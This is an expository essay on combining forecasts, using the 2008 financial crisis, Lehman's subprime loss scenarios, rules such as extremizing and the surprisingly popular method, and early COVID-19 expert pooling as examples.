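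The direction of forecast revisions is another, weaker check. If a forecast already includes everything its makers know, the next revision is as likely to be up as down. A string of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters are absorbing news too slowly. Ahir and Loungani quote the economist William Nordhaus, who wrote in 1987 that forecasters break bad news to themselves slowly. In the recession years Ahir and Loungani studied, the average forecast fell a little every month but never far enough.

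The 2008 revisions appear to fit that pattern. The Wall Street Journal panel put the odds of a recession at 23% in June 2007, 40% in January 2008 and 49% in February. In August 2008 the Survey of Professional Forecasters expected unemployment of 6.0% through the third quarter of 2009. Its forecast for the fourth quarter of that year was 7.7% in the November survey and 8.9% in the next one, according to the Philadelphia Fed, which runs the survey. Unemployment reached about 10%.

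This check can give false alarms, because three revisions in a row will go the same way a quarter of the time by chance alone, and real bad news also tends to arrive in runs. The pattern also became clear only after the recession had started.

Official forecasts would not have helped. Ahir and Loungani found that the forecasts of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were almost identical to the private averages. An independent evaluation found that the International Monetary Fund's short-term forecasts were about as accurate as private ones and also tended to overestimate growth in a crisis.

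### Why agreement did not mean certainty

It is tempting to read the spread of a group's forecasts as a measure of how uncertain the future is. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, showed what this leaves out. They split each forecaster's error into a part that comes from shocks to the whole economy, which everybody misses together, and a part that is peculiar to the forecaster. The variances then add up:

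uncertainty = disagreement + variance of common shocks

Only the disagreement can be seen in the forecasts, because the common shocks have not happened yet.

In the error model, disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ) and the variance of common shocks is σ²ρ. Growth forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters implied a ρ of about 0.8, which makes the common variance four times as large as the disagreement. The typical error of a large group's average is the square root of the common variance, or twice the standard deviation of the individual forecasts. If fifty economists' growth forecasts have a standard deviation of half a point, their average will typically miss by about one point. If their errors were independent, the expected miss would be half a point divided by the square root of fifty, or 0.07 points.

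Doubling the spread would still have been far too little in 2008. The New York Fed's 70% range for growth corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.25 points, so a miss of 5.9 points was nearly five standard deviations. Forecasters estimated the variance of common shocks from past errors, and the years from 1986 to 2006 contained no common shock of that size. This is consistent with Lahiri and Sheng's finding that disagreement is a good stand-in for uncertainty only when the forecasting environment is stable and the horizon short. It is also consistent with the weak link Reia and Fontanari found between spread and error, which was weakest a year ahead.

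The spread of forecasts did not give a useful warning either. Stekler and Talwar (2011), in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, measured it in the Wall Street Journal's monthly surveys of 50 to 60 economists. For short-range forecasts, the standard deviation rose at the turning point, kept rising through the recession and fell as the economy reached bottom. They ask whether disagreement could serve as an indicator in future, but in this case it rose only once the recession had begun.

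They also found that the average often didn't describe a common view. From October 2008 to July 2009, forecasts for the current quarter had a long tail on the optimistic side, so a few hopeful economists pulled up the average while output collapsed. The median had similar errors because the typical economist was also too hopeful.

The economists' forecasts did contain some knowledge, since they beat a rule that always predicts no change. That rule's average error is roughly the average size of the quarterly changes in output. Over the recession and the first year or so of recovery, the panel's average error was about 75% of that size one quarter ahead and more than 80% two quarters ahead.

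### Why so many forecasters made the same mistake

Forecasters learned from the same calm period, the mid-1980s to 2007, which economists call the Great Moderation because American recessions were rare and mild. Potter considers the resulting complacency the biggest failure. Mortgage analysts had even less relevant data, because their records of individual loans contained almost no subprime mortgages from before 1998, and house prices had risen ever since.

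The forecasters also shared assumptions about how the economy works. Potter's reasons for the New York Fed staff's errors include research that found no convincing evidence of overpriced housing, and a belief in efficient markets that discouraged the staff from looking closely at new kinds of mortgage finance. The staff understood from mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible, but did not work out how it would affect jobs and output until 2008. Stekler and Talwar suspect that many economists reasoned by analogy with the 2001 recession, or with the 1987 stock market crash, which did not lead to a recession. Japan's long slump, the financial crises in emerging countries and the Great Depression would have been better analogies.

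Central banks and many private economists were forecasting the same thing, the most likely path of the economy, although different forecasting methods could have produced different mistakes. Alessi, Ghysels and colleagues (2014), in *Central Bank Macroeconomic Forecasting during the Global Financial Crisis*, explain that the New York Fed's main forecast is "modal", meaning that it describes this most likely path. The staff work out the risks around it separately. Suppose there is an 85% chance of 2.5% growth and a 15% chance that output falls by 3%. The modal forecast is 2.5%, while the probability-weighted average is about 1.7%. If every member of a group reports the most likely outcome, the pooled forecast leaves out the unlikely disaster, even if every member has thought about it.

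Incentives push in the same direction. Ahir and Loungani point out that a forecaster may lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they gain by correctly predicting one. A forecaster who misses a recession that everyone else missed doesn't stand out. At the New York Fed, the staff rework the forecast until they can explain and defend it to senior management. This is sensible, but an unusual forecast is presumably harder to defend.

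Forecasters can also see one another's numbers, since the results of these surveys are public. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing others' estimates affects a crowd. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Each student answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or every member's estimate, depending on the question.

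Students who saw the others' answers moved towards them. The spread shrank and the students became more confident, but the error of the group's average hardly fell. By the error identity, copying does make individuals more accurate on average, because it brings them closer to the pooled answer. But it misleads anyone who later reads the forecasts and takes their agreement as confirmation.

It is hard to say how much of this happened before 2008. Students guessing at facts they don't know have good reason to follow one another, and economists who study the same data with the same models would agree without seeing one another's forecasts. A reader can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these causes led forecasters to agree, but each makes a narrow spread less reassuring.

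### Lehman's house-price scenarios

The clearest record of what the experts knew comes from the analysts who valued subprime mortgages. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reviews reports that five large banks wrote for investors between 2004 and 2006. In August 2005, one of the banks estimated how much investors would lose on a typical pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices, and gave each assumption a probability. The 2008 paper does not name the bank, but *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) identifies it as Lehman Brothers.

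| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Share of the loans lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Base | slowing to +5% | 50% | between 1% and 6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

House prices over the next three years did slightly worse than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the expected loss on comparable loans was about 22%. Lehman's analysts had in effect estimated how much investors would lose if prices fell by 5% a year. Their estimate of 17.1% was good, considering that their data contained no such fall.

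An investor needed to know the unconditional expected loss, which is the sum of each scenario's loss multiplied by its probability. The two bad scenarios contribute 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1, or about 2.5 percentage points. The other three have a combined probability of 80% and losses of 1% to 6%, so they add 0.8 to 4.8 points. The expected loss was therefore roughly 3% to 7%, at most about a third of the eventual loss, and nearly all of the error came from the probabilities.

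Other banks also understood what falling prices would do. Charts that one bank published in April 2006, when extended to a 20% fall in prices, imply that 35% of borrowers would be behind on their payments and that investors would lose 4% within two years. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%. Gerardi and colleagues also fitted a foreclosure model to Massachusetts records from 2000 to 2004, when prices were rising, and then applied it to the later price falls. The model accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 on homes bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63% of those on homes bought in 2005.

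The rating agency Standard & Poor's made the opposite mistake. In September 2005 its analysts tested a scenario in which house prices fell by 30% for half of the loans and by 10% for the rest, which was very close to what happened. But they estimated losses of only 5.8% and concluded that none of the bonds with good ratings would be affected. Analysts at one of the banks objected that this was less than half of their own estimate for the same scenario. They were right, but they were still optimistic about subprime mortgages because they didn't expect prices to fall.

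The economist Deborah Lucas argued in a comment on the paper by Gerardi and colleagues that the fact that a meltdown happened doesn't prove 5% was an unreasonable probability for it. Past house prices are better evidence. One bank called the risk of a national fall in prices remote because prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Analysts at another bank replied that this was true only before adjusting for inflation, and that real house prices had fallen many times. Foote and colleagues cite a calculation that real prices rose by less than 1% a year from 1890 to 2004. Weighting Lehman's five scenarios by their probabilities gives growth of about 5% a year, well above that rate even after adding normal inflation. Lehman gave a combined probability of 30% to the scenarios with growth of 8% or more, and 20% to those with no growth or a fall.

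Lucas also doubted that the reports showed what analysts really believed. Banks use research reports to sell securities, and giving a crash a high probability would have amounted to telling customers to sell. If so, the shared error in the reports came partly from salesmanship, and analysts were privately gloomier. Foote and colleagues have good evidence against this view, because insiders bet their own money. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives of the investment bank Bear Stearns had invested heavily in two of its own funds that failed in 2007. Mistaken beliefs and salesmanship can both be part of the explanation, but people who secretly expected a crash would not have kept so much of the risk.

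### People who did see it coming

Some people foresaw the crisis. Potter acknowledges that analysts who distrusted the Great Moderation, such as the economist Nouriel Roubini, judged the danger much more accurately than the New York Fed's staff or most professional forecasters. The hedge fund manager John Paulson bought insurance against subprime defaults in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. This seems to show that the knowledge existed and that other forecasts outweighed it in the pool.

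To judge how much these successes mean, we would need to know how many similar warnings had failed. A commenter on Potter's post linked to a web page listing people who had predicted the bust, but such a list leaves out everyone who predicted a crash in 1995 or 2002. If 1,000 commentators write about the economy and 2% of them, chosen at random, predict a disaster each year, then 20 of them will seem to have foreseen the disaster whenever one comes. Some warnings were also very early. In 1997 two Goldman Sachs economists, William Dudley and Edward McKelvey, wrote that long expansions encourage debt and complacency and make the eventual recession worse. They described the mechanism well, but the crisis came ten years later, and an investor who acted on the warning immediately would have missed most of the boom.

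Ahir and Loungani's figures allow a small count of false alarms, but only in average forecasts, not in those of individual pessimists. In September 2009, when the crisis was still recent, the average forecasts showed recessions in eight countries for the following year, and three of the eight were correct. Apart from that year, forecasters have failed to predict recessions that happened far more often than they have predicted ones that didn't.

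Experience in the field would have been a poor guide to picking the right people in advance, since the firms with the most experience lost the most. Foote and colleagues describe Paulson and his lieutenant Paolo Pellegrini as complete outsiders who had never traded mortgages, and potential investors were unenthusiastic about them.

Past accuracy would have been a poor guide too, because forecasters who expect calm score well over twenty calm years. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a severe recession every year and another gives 10%. After twenty years without one, their squared errors add up to 0.002 and 0.2, so the first forecaster's total error is a hundred times smaller. When a recession comes in the twenty-first year, their squared errors for that year are 0.98 and 0.81. The totals are now 0.98 and 1.01, so the first forecaster is still slightly ahead. Some methods for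 finding a knowledgeable minority don't rely on track records, and they matter for the choice of a combining rule.

The arguments were easier to check than the people making them. Anyone could have adjusted the house-price series for inflation and seen that "prices never fall" was wrong. Property records from Massachusetts covered a housing slump in the early 1990s, but as far as Gerardi and colleagues could tell, the industry rarely used them. These checks would have shown that the low probabilities in the banks' reports rested on a short and unusually favourable record, though they would not have shown when prices would fall.

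### Planning for something worse than the forecast

In early 2009, American regulators ran a stress test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, to judge whether the largest banks could survive the recession. They assumed a recession longer and deeper than the consensus forecast and calculated whether each of 19 banks would still have enough capital, the money that absorbs losses. Ten fell short and together had to add about $75 billion.

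This policy used the kind of knowledge that Lehman's analysts had in 2005, about what would happen if things went badly. It did not require anyone to estimate the probability of the bad scenario, which the analysts had got wrong. Potter adds that the test could make the scenario less likely, because banks with enough capital to get through a deep recession can keep lending during one.

A stress test still depends on the scenario being bad enough. The regulators' harsher scenario had unemployment averaging 8.9% in 2009, compared with 8.4% in the Survey of Professional Forecasters early that year. The actual average was 9.3%. The regulators had added a margin to the consensus, but the forecasters' shared error was larger, at least for that year. The estimates of losses under the scenario also have to be right. In 2005, Standard & Poor's chose a severe enough fall in house prices, but its analysts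 still concluded that the bonds were safe.

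## Choosing a rule for combining forecasts

A stress test works without a probability, but many decisions need one, so someone has to combine a group's probabilities into a single number. Suppose ten forecasters all started at even odds on a yes-or-no event, and each now says 70%. The right pooled forecast depends on why they changed their estimates.

Each forecaster may have found a separate piece of evidence. Going from 50% to 70% changes the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, so each piece multiplied the odds by 7/3. If the pieces are independent, meaning that a flaw in one doesn't make a flaw in another more likely, the reader can multiply the odds by 7/3 ten times, which gives about 4,784:1, or 99.98%.

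If only two of the ten found evidence and the other eight repeated what those two told them, the odds are (7/3)², about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. If all ten read the same report, it should count once, and the answer is 70%. If nobody has any evidence and 70% is just a number that feels right, the forecasts give no reason to leave the starting point of 50%.

| What the ten forecasters know | Right pooled forecast | Exponent a (explained below) |
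|---|---|---|
| Each has separate evidence | 99.98% | 10 |
| Two have separate evidence, eight repeat their figure | 84% | 2 |
| All have read the same report | 70% | 1 |
| Nobody has any evidence | 50% | 0 |

The ten forecasts are the same in every row, so a rule that uses only them must return the same number each time. Anyone who picks a rule is therefore assuming something about what each forecaster knows, even if they just take an average.

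### Four common rules

The mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of forecasters:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle probability when they are in order, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even.

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability:

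O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled forecast = O / (1 + O)

Extremizing is an extra step. It takes a pooled probability p and pushes it away from 50%:

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

This is the same as raising the odds to the power a. An exponent of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a larger one makes it more extreme, and an exponent of 0 always gives 50%. When forecasters who started from even odds all give the same figure, the right exponent is the number of separate pieces of evidence behind that figure, as the table shows.

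For the ten forecasters, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 70%, which is right if the forecasters read the same report. The rules give different results when forecasters disagree. The earlier forecasts of 2%, 5% and 20% have a mean of 9%, a median of 5% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to about 6%.

As with the guesses about the space shuttle's fuel, a few wild answers can pull the mean far from the median. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires what a barrel of oil cost in 1970. The median guess was $1.50 and the mean was about $64, while the correct answer is $1.80. For the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 324 metres, the median was 200 and the mean was 344. The median, which ignores how large the high guesses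 are, was more accurate than the mean for the oil price but less accurate for the tower.

The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to probabilities near 0% or 100%. If nine forecasters say 10% and one says one in a million, the mean probability is 9%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.4%. A single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, which is awkward for events that have never happened, since someone may well call them impossible. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes another flaw, which is that the results may not add up to 100%. If exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others, the geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total below 100%. The mean gives each a third.

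According to *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, the mean suits forecasters with redundant information, and a geometric-type rule suits forecasters with independent sources. Satopää similarly proves that the mean gives full weight to what everybody knows, because every forecast already contains it, but too little weight to what only one forecaster knows.

### The argument for extremizing

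*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) starts from the observation that average probabilities tend to be too close to 50%.

Part of the explanation is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the best possible forecast is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. One forecaster makes the odds ten times too high and says 99.9%, while another makes them ten times too low and says 90.8%. Their mistakes are equally large in odds, but the mean of their forecasts is 95.4%, because there is far more room below 99% than above it. The median of a large group and the geometric mean of odds don't have this problem.

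But the median also needed extremizing, which puzzled Baron and colleagues. They suggest that forecasters hold back because each knows they are missing information. A forecaster whose evidence points strongly to "yes" may say 60% because other evidence might point the other way. This is sensible for one person, but if the others hold the missing evidence and mostly lean the same way, the pooled forecast should be more extreme, as with the two doctors.

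They tested the formula on nearly 2,000 people's forecasts of international events from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. On 80 questions with two possible answers, the best exponent for the mean was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on the question and 3.08 among the rest. For the median, the best exponents were 1.78 and 2.34, respectively. People who think they know more presumably make less cautious forecasts, which need less adjustment. With the best exponent, the Brier score of the less expert group's mean fell from 0.196 to 0.139.

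That is a large improvement, though somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the exponents on the same questions they used to score them. However, leaving out one question at a time hardly changed the exponents. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used data from more than 1,300 experts to build a related rule, which extremizes the geometric mean of the odds with a single parameter.

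The argument depends on forecasters missing different information. Baron and colleagues say the exponent should be 1 if all the forecasters know they have all the available information. They also assume that the forecasters' errors are equally likely to fall on either side of the best possible forecast, which would not hold if the forecasters shared an error.

### How much the evidence overlaps

The partial information framework assumes that forecasts differ because forecasters use different, partly overlapping, sets of information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates it with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the pooled forecast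 should be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both heads, it should be 4/5.

To get beyond coins, they imagine all the information about an event as a pool of tiny pieces, some in favour of the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, adds up what is in it to get a sum X, and works out the chance that the whole total is positive. With bell-curve assumptions the forecast is

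p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ))

where Φ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets. A forecaster who sees nothing says 50%, and one who sees everything says 0% or 100%.

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both say 70%. Each must have seen a sum of about 0.44. If their shares don't overlap, they have together seen 60% of the pool and a sum of 0.88, which gives a pooled forecast of 92%. If half of each share is common to both, the best forecast from their two numbers is 77%. If their shares are the same, it is 70%.

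The odds calculation gave 84% for two forecasters with separate evidence, and this model gives 92%. The odds calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent given the outcome, while in this model they are independent overall and the outcome is their sum. So even a reader who knows the evidence is separate must assume something about how it relates to the event.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also prove that, for a rule closely related to the geometric mean of odds, moving the combined forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt whenever the forecasters' information differs. The proof assumes that the forecasters are calibrated and that the event starts at even odds. They leave out bias to focus on noise, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes that all the forecasters share.

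Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, extend the model to other kinds of forecast and estimate the overlap in forecasters' information without knowing any outcomes. In the extended model, a forecaster whose predictions vary more from question to question is using more information, and two forecasters whose predictions vary together are using the same information. The method needs many questions and calibrated forecasters. Satopää and colleagues warn that combining entirely arbitrary forecasts is unlikely to improve accuracy.

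### Extremizing a shared error

Extremizing would have worsened the forecast of the economists the Wall Street Journal surveyed in February 2008, during the crisis. Their answers implied about a 19% chance of a recession worse than the previous two. With an exponent of 2.5, a typical value for the mean in the study by Baron and colleagues, the 19% becomes 2.6%. The recession was far worse than the previous two, so the Brier score would have risen from 0.66 to 0.95.

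One bad case doesn't refute the rule. Replacing 19% with 2.6% improves the average Brier score if severe recessions follow such forecasts less than about 11% of the time, and worsens it otherwise. But the economists had mostly looked at the same data from calm decades, so their agreement was little reason to move the forecast further from 50%.

Some of Baron and colleagues' questions also had such surprising outcomes that the best exponent was negative, meaning the group would have done better by reversing its forecast. An exponent that works well on average over 80 questions, most of them about familiar kinds of event, may be a bad choice for the surprising ones. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related objection that analysts can choose the exponent freely, which gives them room to adjust the result.

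Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) argue in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* that extremizing should move a pooled forecast away from the base rate, not away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there means the forecasters have seen signs of rain. Extremizing should raise that forecast, but the usual formula lowers it to 27%.

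They reason that every forecast already contains the base rate, so combining n forecasts counts it n times when it should count once. If the forecasters' evidence is independent, the correction is to multiply their odds together and divide by the base-rate odds n − 1 times. If they share evidence, the average should be moved less far from the base rate, and Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it should sometimes be moved towards the base rate instead.

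For an unprecedented event, people may disagree about whether to push the combined forecast up or down. Suppose two forecasters have separate evidence and both say 20%. If they started from 5%, both found reasons to think the event more likely, and together they imply about 54%. If they started from 50%, both found reasons to think it less likely, and together they imply about 6%. If they started from 20%, neither has learned anything, and the combined forecast is 20%. Without a base rate, nobody can tell which case applies, and forecasters who chose different reference classes started from different probabilities.

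### Asking forecasters what the others will say

In Rilling's method, people predict the others' average guess, and answers to similar questions can show how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* describes a group in which each forecaster sees one private signal and one shared signal. The forecasters predict the sum of all the signals, each of which averages zero. If the group is large, no rule that uses only these forecasts can guarantee a real improvement over ignoring them and predicting zero.

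Asking one forecaster to predict another's forecast solves the problem. Suppose the common signal is 3 and three forecasters' private signals are 1, −2 and 2, so the truth is their total, 4. The forecasts are 4, 1 and 5. Their mean is 3.3, and their sum is 10 because it counts the common signal three times. The first forecaster doesn't know the second's private signal, so the first's best prediction of the second's forecast is 3, the common signal. Subtracting 3 from each forecast gives the private signals, and adding these to the common signal gives 4.

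Real overlap is more complicated, because three forecasters out of ten may know some things and seven may know others. The paper shows that one question per expert is still enough in principle, but some of those questions require long chains of reasoning about what others believe about others. If the analyst can ask only d questions of n experts, the result in the worst case captures a fraction d/n of the possible improvement. These results assume that the forecasters agree on the starting point and understand how one another's information is distributed. If they have only a common hunch, they will all give it and expect the others to give it, so the method will count the hunch once and return it as the combined forecast.

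A simpler version works for yes-or-no questions. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to answer "yes". They then select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more people give than predicted. For example, most people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people don't, so they predict many "yes" answers, and "no" ends up more popular than predicted.

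In the model of this case, 2/3 of people say yes. Yes-voters expect 6/7 of the others to say yes, and no-voters expect 5/7 to. On average, people predict that about 81% will say yes, but only 67% do. "Yes" is less popular than predicted, so the method picks "no".

They compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, 2/3 of people again say yes, and the voters on each side are as confident as before. But yes-voters now expect half of the others to say yes, and no-voters expect a quarter, so the average prediction is about 42%. More people say yes than predicted, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the method picks it. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both questions right, because those are the same in the two cases while the right answers are opposite.

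Over 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The art price questions involve a shared error much like those in forecasts of rare events. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, and each uses this knowledge to judge a work, so a majority vote counts it repeatedly. The average professional has a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel does so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

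The method needs neither a track record nor a verifiable answer, which makes it attractive for unprecedented events. But Prelec and colleagues note that if people's evidence is incomplete or misleading, the best answer given that evidence may be wrong. In a crowd with only a common hunch, ideal respondents would all vote the same way and predict that everyone else would too, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular. Respondents who can't predict how others will vote may just say 50%, and then the method returns the majority's answer. Something like this seems to have limited it on general-knowledge questions answered by online workers, whose predictions were mostly between 40% and 60%. Errors there fell by only 14%, compared with 48% on state capitals.

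### Testing the forecasters first

Another way to find people who know more is to test everyone. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, a panel of experts estimates both the quantity of interest and test quantities from the same field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) describes a typical panel as having 11 experts and 14 test questions.

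A well-calibrated expert's ranges should miss the truth on one or two of 14 test questions. An expert whose ranges miss it on seven is badly overconfident and gets little or no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions in a weighted linear pool.

Across 49 panels reported by Cooke, averaging the experts' medians produced an average error of 1,472 times the true value, because a few experts were wrong by many orders of magnitude. Combining the experts' distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and weighting by performance reduced it to 2.2. A handful of questions can still strongly affect errors this large, so the ranking of the methods matters more than the exact figures. Much of the gain came from collecting ranges instead of single numbers, which doesn't require testing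 the experts.

He also looked at 40 larger panels to see whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. Agreement was a good sign when the panel as a whole was accurate and a bad sign when it wasn't, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know the answers. The average correlation between the experts, measured by where the truth fell in their distributions, was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, even a huge panel with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent experts.

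Good test questions are hard to find when an event has no precedent. Volcano experts can be tested on past eruptions or on how much a lava dome will grow next week. For an unprecedented event, the analyst must use questions from related subjects and hope that skill carries over, which it may not. Before the 2008 crisis, a test on mortgage losses from 2000 to 2005 would have covered only years of rising house prices, and confident optimists could have passed it.

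If nobody on the panel has relevant knowledge, the test can still help by favouring people who admit how little they know. Combining their answers should then give a wide range, but the middle of that range is no more trustworthy than any other guess.

Forecasting tournaments use a similar idea for probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list putting the best forecasters together in elite teams as one of five reasons for their team's success. Small groups of this kind can beat large crowds because averaging removes little more noise after the first few members. Suppose the error correlation is 0.5 and there is no bias. The average of a thousand forecasters then has about half the squared error of a typical member. If five better forecasters have individual squared errors 20% smaller and the same correlation, their average has 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5/5), or 48%, of the typical crowd member's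 squared error, slightly less than the crowd's.

Picking the best forecasters reduces the shared error only if they are less prone to it than the others. When nobody knows anything relevant, an elite team carefully interprets the same limited public record that everyone else has. Its forecast may be less overconfident than the crowd's, but it adds no evidence about the event.

### Letting small groups talk

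Seeing other people's numbers made the students in Zurich agree without making their average much more accurate. Talking can do more, because people exchange reasons as well as numbers. In the Buenos Aires experiment, the crowd at a public event first answered eight general-knowledge questions individually, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five to discuss four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again.

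The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. People's second answers also improved on the questions the groups had discussed, but on the other questions a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues tried seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and none reproduced the groups' accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students mostly said they had shared arguments and reasoned together.

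Some of the discussed questions suit this. One was to find the sum of the numbers on a roulette wheel. Someone who remembers that the numbers go up to 36 and someone who knows how to add such a series can work out together that the answer is 666, though neither could alone. The group's knowledge is divided among its members, as it was between the doctors with the scan and the blood test.

When asked how many Roman emperors there were, the crowd gave an average of 19.5 and a median of 10. The true figure is 134 according to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, and 131 according to the preprint. Stafford attributes the underestimate to a shared error, in which people count the famous emperors they can remember. The crowd also underestimated the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, with an average guess of 18.6 against a true figure of 73.

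The groups didn't discuss either question, so the experiment doesn't show that discussion corrects a shared error. A rough calculation suggests that it would have helped only a little. If one person in a hundred knew the number of emperors, about 5% of groups of five would include such a person. Even if each of those groups adopted the right answer and the others stayed at 19.5, the average would rise only to about 25.

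The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, writing for NPR, noted in KRCU's *No Man Is An Island* (2018) that the evidence consisted of two studies on trivia and general knowledge. Later results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that whether discussion makes a group more accurate depends on how biased its members are, and that small groups do better than large ones. Navajas and colleagues also found that discussion made members of the same group more alike and pushed different groups further apart. A group that knows nothing relevant will probably still reach an answer in a minute, and agreement may make its members surer of it.

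Discussion can be useful for an unprecedented event even if nobody knows the answer, because it reveals the reasons behind the forecasts. *Tell Me Why* (2025) studies ways of paying forecasters for their explanations as well as their probabilities when their information overlaps. If ten people say 70% and explain why, a reader can check whether their reasons differ. If they all make the same argument, it justifies a pooled forecast of 70% at most, and less if the argument is bad.

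## Pooling ranges instead of single numbers: early COVID-19 forecasts

Much of the improvement in Cooke's expert panels came from asking people for ranges instead of single numbers. Researchers tried this in early 2020 with COVID-19, which had only just appeared. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys, from mid-February to mid-May, in which infectious disease modellers forecast the American outbreak. Between 15 and 22 of them answered each week, and 41 took part at least once.

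People knew little about COVID-19 at the start of the pandemic. McAndrew's *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19* lists the questions from the first survey. One was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases on 1 April. The country had about 139,000 by 29 March.

### How a linear pool works

McAndrew and Reich combined the experts' answers with a linear pool like Cooke's, which averages whole probability distributions, but they gave every expert the same weight. For example, if three experts forecast how many cases a country will have confirmed by Sunday, and each divides 100% among four ranges, the pool averages the three percentages for each range.

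| Cases by Sunday | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 80% | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 33.3% |
| 20,000 to 40,000 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 23.3% |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 13.3% |

Each number in the last column is the sum of the three experts' probabilities divided by three. With E experts, the formula is

f(x) = (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)) / E

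where f₁(x) is the probability that the first expert gives to the value x, and so on.

If the probability is spread evenly within each range, the experts' medians are about 6,300, 15,700 and 36,000 cases, which average 19,300. That average doesn't show that one expert gives a 40% chance to more than 40,000 cases. The linear pool still gives that outcome a 13% chance.

Averaging the ends of the experts' 90% ranges also gives a narrower range than the linear pool does. The experts' ranges are 600 to 17,500, 5,000 to 35,000, and 15,000 to 75,000, so the averaged range is 6,900 to 42,500. The linear pool's 90% range is 1,700 to 65,000. If the country turns out to have 55,000 cases, only the pool's range contains the outcome.

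The reason is that drawing a number from the linear pool is the same as picking one expert at random and then drawing a number from that expert's distribution. The result varies because each expert is unsure, and also because different experts would have given different answers. The two variances add up:

variance of the pool = average variance of the experts' own distributions + spread of the experts' means

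Suppose ten experts forecast inflation. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the central forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points. The pooled forecast's standard deviation is the square root of 1 + 4, or about 2.2 points. An analyst who had only the central forecasts and treated them as independent measurements would calculate a standard error of about 0.6 points.

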